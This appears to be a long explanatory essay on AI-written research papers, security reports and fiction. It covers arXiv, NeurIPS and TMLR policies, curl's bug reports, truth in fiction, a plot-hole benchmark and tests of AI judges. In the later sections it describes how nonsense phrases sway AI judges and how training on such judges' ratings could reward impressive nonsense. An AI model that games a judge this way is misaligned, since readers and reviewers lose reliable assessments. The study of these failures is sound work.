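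On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), this is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and the limit covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. Three co-authors who take turns submitting could therefore still post six papers a month, while a person working alone with a model could post two.

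The cap applies however authors write their papers. arXiv allows them to use AI if they disclose it, and its complaint is mostly about the number of weak papers. Gault (2026) quotes it as objecting to "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written papers of low value. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks.

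Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit now ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have, even though researchers with AI tools and automated experiments may legitimately produce results much faster than before. She discloses that she "ranted to Claude" about her grievances, had it organise them into a post, and then argued with it and revised the draft. A detector might well flag the post, but the argument is clear and her own. Her objection has some force, since a numerical limit treats a prolific good researcher like a careless one, though it would have more if arXiv had a quick way to tell them apart.

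arXiv has a separate penalty for unchecked text. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples are references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Such traces prove that nobody read the text carefully, though the main result could still be right. The rule also catches only careless authors, because deleting the note removes the evidence without making the numbers any more real.

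*AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, cites a Columbia University study of biomedical papers in the PubMed Central archive. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose fourteenfold, from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026, though more than 99% of papers still had no detected fake. False claims with genuine references are harder to find, and this count does not include them.

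### NeurIPS checks who wrote the words

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. For 2026, its chairs required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. They then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window that it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. A paper's score is its percentage of flagged windows, so a paper can score 100% even if a model didn't write every word.

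NeurIPS (2026) compared the track with others:

| Papers | Number | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT conference, 2022 (before ChatGPT) | 159 | 0% | 0% |

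The growth between the two years is clear, but the level depends heavily on the settings. Shortening the windows to about 100 words cut the share of 2026 position papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it. With them, only seven of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored at least 90%. To avoid false accusations, the chairs used the shorter windows for their decisions.

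The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, without review. Of these, 22 had scores that might otherwise have passed, but their authors had denied using AI or made no declaration. For another 123 papers, the chairs asked for a version history, which had to show that the substance existed before the model edited the text and that people had checked the result.

None of this tests whether a paper's argument is sound, so a muddled paper written by hand would pass and a good argument that a model drafted from one sentence of instructions would fail. The chairs know this, but their reason is that a reviewer can't tell from AI text whether the author has checked every line, so the reviewer has to check it. They add that slick AI text can drift far from what the author meant, which matters more in a paper that makes an argument than in one that reports data.

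The rule may deprive second-language authors of some of the benefit that Kusumegi and colleagues found, because the chairs classed translation by a model as only borderline permissible. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses in their trial, but the trial's ten passages are too few to rule out occasional mistakes. Other editors are more wary of detectors. *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* also rejects AI-written papers, but *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (2026) says that an editor checks every case by hand and that rejecting a paper on a detector's result alone is bad practice.

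### An editor questions the authors

The most important question in the *Acceptance Criteria* of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims. According to 机器之心, submissions to the journal tripled in a year, and single-author submissions rose thirteenfold. The share of submissions that TMLR rejects without review has risen from about 6% in 2023 to about 53% now.

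In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were heading for such a rejection and invited their authors to a conversation. According to TMLR, most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. 机器之心 reports that one paper's authors withdrew it, one author was too busy and one missed the appointment, which left seven papers. Shah asked about the problem each paper addressed, its notation and where it supported the results in its abstract, and then about particular formulas and experiments.

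Only one paper's author answered every question. For three other papers, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details. The last three papers each had a single author, and none of these authors could answer the basic questions. Two seemed to understand almost nothing of what they had submitted, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported several key results. In another meeting, an author explaining an analysis unintentionally described p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

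Shah's conversations show that some people submit technical papers whose vocabulary they could not explain. He chose the papers informally from those he already expected to reject, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common this is. Shah does not object to AI itself and used a language model to help him read the papers.

### Why ask about a symbol?

A referee who reads a paper on rockets can check that m0, the starting mass, appears in the right places. This doesn't show that the author knows what m0 stands for, because a model will usually place it correctly either way. An author who did the calculation can say at once whether m0 includes the payload and the empty tanks, and what would happen to Δv if it didn't, but one who has only read the model's text will find this hard unless the text mentions it.

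The question works because it is unexpected and the author has to answer in person. A good spoken answer is still good evidence that the author understands the paper, but a well-written definition of m0 no longer is, because an author with time and a computer can get one from a model. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later emailed Shah answers, and Pangram rated both authors' answers as entirely AI-generated.

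The conversation tests the author's understanding rather than the paper's correctness. The one author who answered every question had a serious error in a main claim, and admitted it when Shah pointed it out. TMLR rejected that paper too, but invited a corrected version. Conversely, Lean has checked Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, although he had not mastered the mathematics around it. Papers with no such check need someone who can find and correct the errors, and an author who can't explain the notation is unlikely to do it.

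Shah's conversations took him 20 to 25 hours, so he and three colleagues built an automated version. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervised exam in which a language model writes questions about a paper and marks the answers. Authors must spot an altered fact, explain a choice the paper doesn't justify, define a concept it uses without explaining, and name a condition under which its method would fail. The team tested the exam on 31 researchers, who each had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about one of their own papers and another 15 minutes to answer eight about an unfamiliar one.

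In the exam, a randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. Scores on unfamiliar papers were not significantly higher when the paper was from the researcher's own field, so general expertise seems not to have been enough, although 31 people are too few to rule out a modest advantage. The multiple-choice questions about altered facts were nearly useless because people could search the paper for the answer. One participant had a model explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand but still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

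Payan and colleagues say that an author who is able to check a paper may not have done so, and that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate data. They also warn against treating a poor result as proof of misconduct, because an author may fail if a co-author wrote that part or if the marking is too rigid. One participant protested when the marking scheme conflicted with their answer about something they had designed themselves. Some participants worried that the exam would measure typing speed and fluency in English, which would disadvantage some of the people whom AI writing tools help most. 机器之心 reports that the lowest error rate in the study was about 20%.

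In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), TMLR's editors announce that from January 2027 they will still require some authors to take the automated interview before their papers can go to full review. With an error rate near 20%, it will matter a lot whether a person checks each failure.

To deal with weak papers, the journal will expect more ambition than it did a year or two ago, and will class research that needs only a few generic prompts to an AI system as a student project. Since August, its criteria have also put more weight on clear writing. The editors complained that current AI prose is often roundabout and so full of jargon that it is hard to understand. Using many technical terms, even correctly, now counts against a paper if it makes the paper hard to read. To help check soundness, the journal has since July given every submission one AI-written review alongside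 the human ones, and a human editor still decides.

### Security reports sent to curl

Software security is a useful comparison because a maintainer can often settle a technical claim by reading or running the code. The project behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay for reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. During 2025 it received so many bad AI-written reports that fewer than one in twenty reports was useful, according to *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, a talk by curl's creator, Stenberg.

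These reports were fluent nonsense. Some described vulnerabilities in functions that did not exist. Others pointed to ordinary uses of strcpy, a standard C function that copies text without checking that there is room for it. This can cause a buffer overflow, in which data spills into neighbouring memory, so a report that links strcpy to a buffer overflow uses both terms correctly. But if an earlier line of the program has already checked the length of the text, there is no overflow and the report is false. A maintainer needs much longer to find that line than the model took to write the report.

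LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes several remedies that Daniel Stenberg tried. He added a form for reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

Even then, AI use was not a reliable sign of a bad report. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Even if he could have enforced a ban on AI, it would have excluded those reports.

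The reports improved within weeks. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that bad AI reports stopped being a problem after curl returned to its former reporting platform in March, although almost every report now involved AI. The share that described real vulnerabilities rose back to about 15% or 16%, while the number of reports doubled again. He expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, which would be a record.

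Better models are a likely cause, but curl had also just stopped paying for reports, which removed the reward for speculative ones. In Stenberg's informal poll, however, maintainers from dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, reported the same trend, and curl's decision is unlikely to have improved the reports those projects received. The change also fits the prediction that models improve fastest where a machine can check their work, since an AI agent can compile the program and try the attack before writing a report.

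Even at a confirmed rate of 15%, about five reports in six do not describe a vulnerability. Many of those five may describe real bugs that no attacker could use, and the models are still poor at judging whether an attacker could use a bug. Such reports are weak as security reports, but the bugs may be worth fixing.

The writing has improved less than the findings. Reports now run to hundreds of lines of convoluted, repetitive explanation, when a short paragraph from a person would often be enough. In April, in a comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Stenberg described "less slop but lots of reports", many of them really good, and said he was spending hours on them every day. Unlike a false report, which could be discarded once somebody had disproved it, a true one needs a fix, a release and a public notice.

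## How fiction changes the standard

A report of a flaw in curl fails if the flaw does not exist, but a thriller can describe an invented flaw in a program and no reader will call the description false. A technical passage in a manual has to tell readers what will happen if they follow it, whereas one in a story has to help them follow the plot or get to know a character. It can do that even if nobody could build the machine it describes.

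The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) compares Lord Macaulay's *History of England* with the historical novels *War and Peace* and *Wolf Hall*. All three depart from the facts, but only Macaulay's book is worse for it. A historical novel still depends, though, on being more or less right about much of its setting. The entry also notes that no feature of style or grammar separates fiction from non-fiction, because a novelist can imitate any feature of non-fiction, including footnotes. So a program that scores only a passage's wording can't determine which standard to apply.

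### What counts as true in a story

"Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" is false about our world, but it is the right answer in a quiz about the stories. In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) explained this with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. In some of these worlds, someone tells the story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if it is true in the worlds of this kind that differ least from our own. A second version of the theory instead uses the ones closest to what the community that produced the story believed the world to be like.

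This explains why many things are true in a story even though its author never wrote them down. The laws of physics carry over unless the story changes them. Objects fall and water boils in Holmes's London because a world where they didn't would differ from ours for no reason given in the story.

The two versions can disagree when an author gets a fact wrong. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake, which he calls a swamp adder, climbed down a bell rope and killed a woman. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes a 1970 article by Carl Gans, who took the snake for a Russell's viper and pointed out that this species is not a constrictor and could not have climbed the rope. Gans concluded that either the snake reached its victim some other way or the case remains open. Under Lewis's first version, Holmes may have been wrong if Gans identified the snake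 correctly. Under the second, if Conan Doyle's readers commonly believed that such a snake could climb a rope, that misconception is true in the story and Holmes solved the case.

### A failed docking

In this invented passage, a ship has just struck a space station too fast and broken the shock absorbers, or dampers, in its docking ring. The ship's engineer explains what happened:

> "Radar's been dead since Tuesday," Dunne said, "so we came in on the lattice ranger, which reads distance off the grain of space. The plan was ten centimetres a second at contact. The radar showed forty, and I let it run. Four times the speed is four times the energy, and the dampers will take five. They sheared anyway, so somebody got at them. People have been docking ships since Gemini 8 in 1967, and we bounced." Behind her the empty port glowed like a verdict the dark had already swallowed.

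The passage has five defects by the standards of a manual, and fiction treats each of them differently:

| Defect | In a manual | In a story |
|---|---|---|
| The lattice ranger does not exist | Makes the procedure useless | Harmless if it keeps working the same way |
| A dead radar shows a speed | Readers can't tell which instrument to trust | A plot hole, unless a later chapter explains it |
| Four times the speed gives four times the energy | Dangerous to anyone who designs with it | Depends on the plot |
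| Gemini 8 docked in 1967 (it was 1966) | A small slip | A small slip, but readers may remember it |
| The port is like a swallowed verdict | Has no place there | A weak image, or atmosphere |

The energy of a moving ship is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so four times the speed gives 16 times the energy. If the ship has a mass of 10,000 kg and the station barely moves, the planned contact releases 50 joules and the real one 800. Dampers that can take five times the planned energy would absorb only 250 joules, so they would break even without sabotage.

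The passage doesn't change the laws of motion, so under Lewis's first version the energy was 16 times the planned amount, whatever Dunne believed. That makes her evidence of sabotage as weak as Holmes's theory about the snake. Lewis's second version probably doesn't make it stronger, because school physics courses teach the correct formula.

An author could also have written the error on purpose. If Dunne knows the formula, she may be lying to hide her own mistake, and the error gives an alert reader an important clue. A claim checker would mark the sentence false whether or not the error was deliberate, but a reader has to finish the story to find out whether it was.

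### Where the gap narrows

The lattice ranger exists only in the story, so no outside fact contradicts it. Term accuracy is also a weaker requirement, because no specialists use the term. A use of it can be wrong only if it conflicts with an earlier use in the story.

Even invented terms can have a shared usage. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) gives the example of a dragon called Scrulch, who breathes fire even if his tale hardly mentions it, because readers combine the tale with what they know from other dragon stories. Science-fiction readers bring similar expectations to a faster-than-light drive. This convention suits language models well because they learn from text how people use words, and there is nothing else to learn about an invented device.

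Jargon can also help a story when the reader doesn't understand it. A reader who has never heard of dampers still learns that Dunne knows about them and that she thinks in numbers when she is upset. In Eriksson's experiment, a meaningless equation made research look better to readers who couldn't judge it. A novelist can use the same effect fairly, because the reader only has to find the engineer believable.

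Nonsense verse is the most extreme case. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, a study of readers, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.5 continue existing Czech poems. One, by T. R. Field, is written in made-up words with Slavic-sounding roots and has the tone of a prayer to Lomikel, a god who lives in the sewers. GPT-4.5 produced more Slavic-sounding words, some of them real Slovak, but its stanza had no trace of a prayer. Nothing in the stanza was false, but it didn't keep to the original's form.

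### A story has to keep its own rules

A technical writer can look up a forgotten fact, but a novelist's facts are often recorded only in the earlier chapters, so a long story has to stay consistent with itself. Conan Doyle was inconsistent about Watson's war wound, placing it in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another.

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a single contradiction would make every statement true in the Holmes stories. Lewis avoids this by splitting an inconsistent story into consistent fragments, and in 1983 he favoured counting a statement as true if it holds in at least one fragment. It is then true that Watson's wound was in the shoulder, and true that it was in the leg, but not true that he had two wounds. Readers can still enjoy the stories because they seldom need both statements at once.

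A manual cannot work this way, because its readers must be able to combine any two statements in it, such as the speed in one chapter and the strength of the dampers in another. Detective stories and hard science fiction, which tries to follow known science, come close to the manual's standard, since their readers also put facts together to work out what happened. Dunne's radar would spoil a mystery about the docking, because a reader could use it to prove either that she knew the speed or that she couldn't have known it.

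### Tests of plot holes

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test of this kind of consistency on Lewis's theory. Let F be the set of statements that are true in a story f. A statement φ in the set is a continuity error if

isTrue(f, F \ {φ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φ),

which means that the rest of the story, without φ, implies that φ is false. The statement that Dunne's radar showed a speed meets this condition. The rest of the passage has the radar dead since Tuesday, and a dead radar shows nothing. That last premise comes from the reader's general knowledge, so Sclar and colleagues also give a wider definition that includes what readers believe.

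The definition works only with Lewis's treatment of contradictions. If ordinary logic is applied to the whole story, the radar makes every other statement an error too. Removing any third statement leaves the two conflicting sentences in place, and together they imply anything, including that the removed statement is false.

To make test stories, the researchers had a language model pick a fact from the first act of an old tale and rewrite the tale as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result, and 207 of about 300 were kept. The researchers added 207 unaltered stories. The stories averaged 731 words, and a second set of 200 fairy tales averaged 2,703 words.

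Each model had to decide whether a story contained an error and, if so, mark the conflicting sentences. The location score gives credit only when both answers are correct.

| | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: location score | Long stories: accuracy | Long stories: location score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 76% | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 0.67 | 56% | 0.35 |
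| o1, medium effort | 70% | 0.65 | 61% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 0.58 | 56% | 0.42 |
| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 0.50 | 51% | 0.51 |

On short stories, the best model did as well as nine undergraduates studying English, but on long ones, the best location score was barely above that of a program that never finds anything. It is unknown how much people's scores would have dropped on the long stories.

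The students' mistakes were mostly overlooked details, while the models raised false alarms, for instance when a character was bluffing or when something magical happened in a fairy tale. A simple program that looked for pairs of contradictory sentences did hardly better than guessing, because two sentences that clash in isolation are often consistent in context.

Length is a problem because any sentence may conflict with any earlier one, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sentences. At 16 words a sentence, the average short story in the test has about 1,000 pairs, the average long one about 14,000 and a novel of 100,000 words nearly 20 million. Some errors show only when three or more sentences are compared. Letting the models reason longer raised the location score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.55 to 0.66, but o3-mini did worse at its highest reasoning setting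 than at its lowest.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do far better on short written tasks with exact rules, so the scores on short stories are out of date. Those gains are weaker evidence of improvement on novels, where a model has to identify which of several thousand earlier sentences matters.

### Plot holes in what models write

Sclar and colleagues also ran their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check of each finding, on stories written by models. The detector reported errors in 27% to 53% of the models' retellings of fairy tales in a modern setting, compared with 14% of the originals. It reported errors in at least 45% of their summaries of longer tales, compared with 31% of the originals. One summary included a dragon's year-long sleep and its pursuit of the prince but left out that the dragon's brothers woke it in between.

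The dragon is a real error, but the percentages are less reliable. The benchmark treats the original tales as free of errors, so the 14% are false alarms by that standard. The comparison for summaries is weaker still, because the originals were longer and the detector did poorly on long stories. The detector also tended to mistake magic for inconsistency, and magic stands out more in a modern setting.

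Some of those reports would still be right. A horse that talks to its owner needs no explanation in a fairy tale. If a model moves the same scene to a modern city and nobody is surprised, the story has a problem, because the fairy tale's rules no longer apply and horses don't talk in the worlds closest to ours.

A story's author knows better than any detector what is supposed to be true in it. Columbia Engineering's *Can AI Understand Literature?* describes a study in which published writers assessed AI summaries of their own unpublished short stories. Because the stories were unpublished, the models had to rely on the text rather than on memory. All three models made faithfulness errors in more than half of the summaries, and they had trouble with subtext and with stories told out of order.

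### Images that mean nothing

Figurative language also makes fluent nonsense harder to spot. Almost every metaphor is literally false, so a reader has to ask what the comparison brings out. "The ship came in like a drunk looking for a keyhole" describes a ship that was wobbling and out of line. The last sentence of the docking passage conveys nothing comparable. A docking port has no obvious likeness to a verdict, and something the dark has swallowed would not glow. But the sentence sounds literary, so a reader who finds no meaning in it may assume they have missed something.

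In August 2025, Christoph Heilig, of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, criticised GPT-5's fiction for images that often made no sense. He also tested how GPT models judge such writing, using versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest in March 2026. An AFP report in The Star, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, describes the tests. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words related to the body, film noir or technology, and had the models rate their literary quality out of ten. The models consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with their reasoning features switched on.

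One of the most extreme versions contained the phrase "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, usually to check that nobody has changed the file, and nothing can bleed through it. The phrase resembles SCIgen's papers in using a real term where no specialist would use it. A computer scientist would see this at once, but might accept the phrase as a metaphor in a literary setting.

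Literary ratings have no single correct answer, and some admired modern poetry is as hard to paraphrase as Heilig's test phrases. A single high rating is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. A consistent preference for nonsense over plain prose is better evidence. Heilig's most telling result came from arguments rather than literature. Adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower a model's evaluation of it, even though a meaningless phrase makes an argument neither better nor worse.

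After his August experiment, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that OpenAI had taught it to recognise them. It may instead have learned about them from web pages that discussed his work. In either case, a model that recognises those particular phrases may still favour new ones like them.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, agreed that such phrases can bypass a model's judgement but was not sure that people are very different. The experiments with irrelevant equations and brain science partly support him, but their effects were mostly modest and specialists were largely unaffected. A fair comparison would have people rate Heilig's own sentences. Shevlin also saw a risk wherever AI systems work with little human oversight, such as at journals that use models to review papers.

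Using an AI judge's ratings to reward a writing model could make the problem worse. If the judge rates impressive nonsense highly, training will produce more of it. Similarly, the radiology project that used GREEN as a reward got longer and more repetitive reports. Heilig worries that models may inherit flaws from each other in this way. This could explain the odd images in GPT-5's own stories, but no one can confirm it unless OpenAI discloses how it trained the model.

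The opposite mistake is to find depth in a plain sentence. *Probabilistische Intuition* (Bajohr, 2026) describes a largely AI-written blog post from 2023 about a panel from the comic strip *Nancy*. A boy who seems to have taken a job in a fishing-tackle shop holds up a tin of bait and says, "They pay me in woims", which is "worms" in a thick Bronx accent. The post treated "woims" as a mystery, suggested it might be short for "warm coins", and cited Umberto Eco on how ambiguity lets readers bring their own experience to a text. Eco did write about ambiguity, so the post used the right terms, but the boy's line wasn't ambiguous.

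### What readers and AI judges prefer

Readers often like AI stories and poems, so their approval is a poor test of whether the writing means anything. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that language models produce kitsch, meaning competent, conventional work that relies on stock emotions. It attributes this to training, in which predicting the next word favours the usual phrase and preference training rewards whatever most raters like.

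To test this, they took ten short stories from the winners of a fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each to a one-sentence premise and wrote a new story from it. Readers who didn't know the origin of the stories then picked the kitschier one of each pair. They generally enjoyed the AI stories more, but their verdicts on kitsch depended on what they took the word to mean:

| What the reader meant by kitsch | Readers | AI story judged kitschier |
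|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky or niche | 27 | 42.2% |
| All | 101 | 59.5% |

Readers who looked for stock emotions found them in the AI stories, while readers who used the word for bad writing more often chose the prizewinner. The competition's judges evidently wanted different things from the paying public, or at least from these readers. But the method may have pushed GPT-4o towards sentiment. One human story shows a man on a park bench sipping from a hidden bottle and leaves the reader to work out why. The premise GPT-4o extracted from it spells out "heartbreaking guilt and despair", so GPT-4o started its story from the emotion rather than the man.

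Marklová and colleagues asked 126 Czech speakers to rate 16 pairs of stanzas, one by the original poet and one by GPT-4.5, and to guess who wrote each. No reader saw both stanzas of a pair. Readers guessed right 45.8% of the time, slightly below chance, and on average rated the AI stanzas at least as highly as the human ones. They gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed were by AI. They may have marked a stanza down because they thought AI wrote it, or guessed that AI wrote it because they disliked it. The study can't distinguish these explanations because readers weren't told who wrote each stanza. Familiarity with poetry did not help readers guess, but most were students or the researchers' acquaintances, and only eight had a professional background in literature.

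AI judges also disagree with one another. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two human raters. GPT-4o tended to score AI texts above human ones, while Claude's scores were closer to the human raters'. Whether people or models appear to write better Persian could therefore depend on the judge.

Combining several ratings into one score can hide nonsense. In a small trial for *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), ChatGPT-5 rated five haiku from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including fluency, coherence and meaningfulness, and combined the ratings into an overall score. If that score is a plain average, a haiku rated 1 for meaningfulness and 5 for everything else still gets 4.4 out of 5.

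### Learning false facts from stories

A novel's errors can give readers false beliefs about the real world. Lewis describes an understanding between some authors and their readers that a story will not depart from what the author believes, at least on general matters. Hard science fiction works this way. Readers who trust the author can learn real physics from an invented voyage, and some will check the calculations.

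He also lists ways fiction can spread error. The author may be mistaken, or may exploit readers' trust to deceive them. An inconsistent story can persuade readers that something impossible is possible, because each part seems fine on its own. Some falsehoods fit so well with what people have already seen that they "need only be stated to be believed". Dunne's rule about energy is a good candidate, since faster things do hit harder and "four times the speed, four times the energy" sounds like common sense.

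In a 2003 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read short stories that mentioned facts about the world, some of them wrong, and then take a general-knowledge test. The correct facts helped readers answer questions, but readers also gave some of the false facts as answers, and often believed they had known them before the experiment. A reader of the docking passage could learn the wrong year for Gemini 8 in the same way, and would have no reason to look it up.

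The energy error could do more damage than the wrong date, because readers might apply it to cars. But it is easier to catch, since anyone who remembers the formula can correct it without a reference book.

None of these studies gave the same technical passage to one group as fiction and to another as instruction, so they can't show how much the label itself matters. Dunne's speech would suit such an experiment. Researchers could replace the lattice ranger with a real instrument, correct what the speech says about radar, and present it to some readers as a scene from a novel and to others as part of an accident report. Half of each group would get the wrong rule about energy and half the right one. Everyone would then estimate how much harder a car hits a wall at four times the speed. If the wrong rule misled the novel readers as much as the report readers, calling the passage fiction would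 not protect readers from its error.
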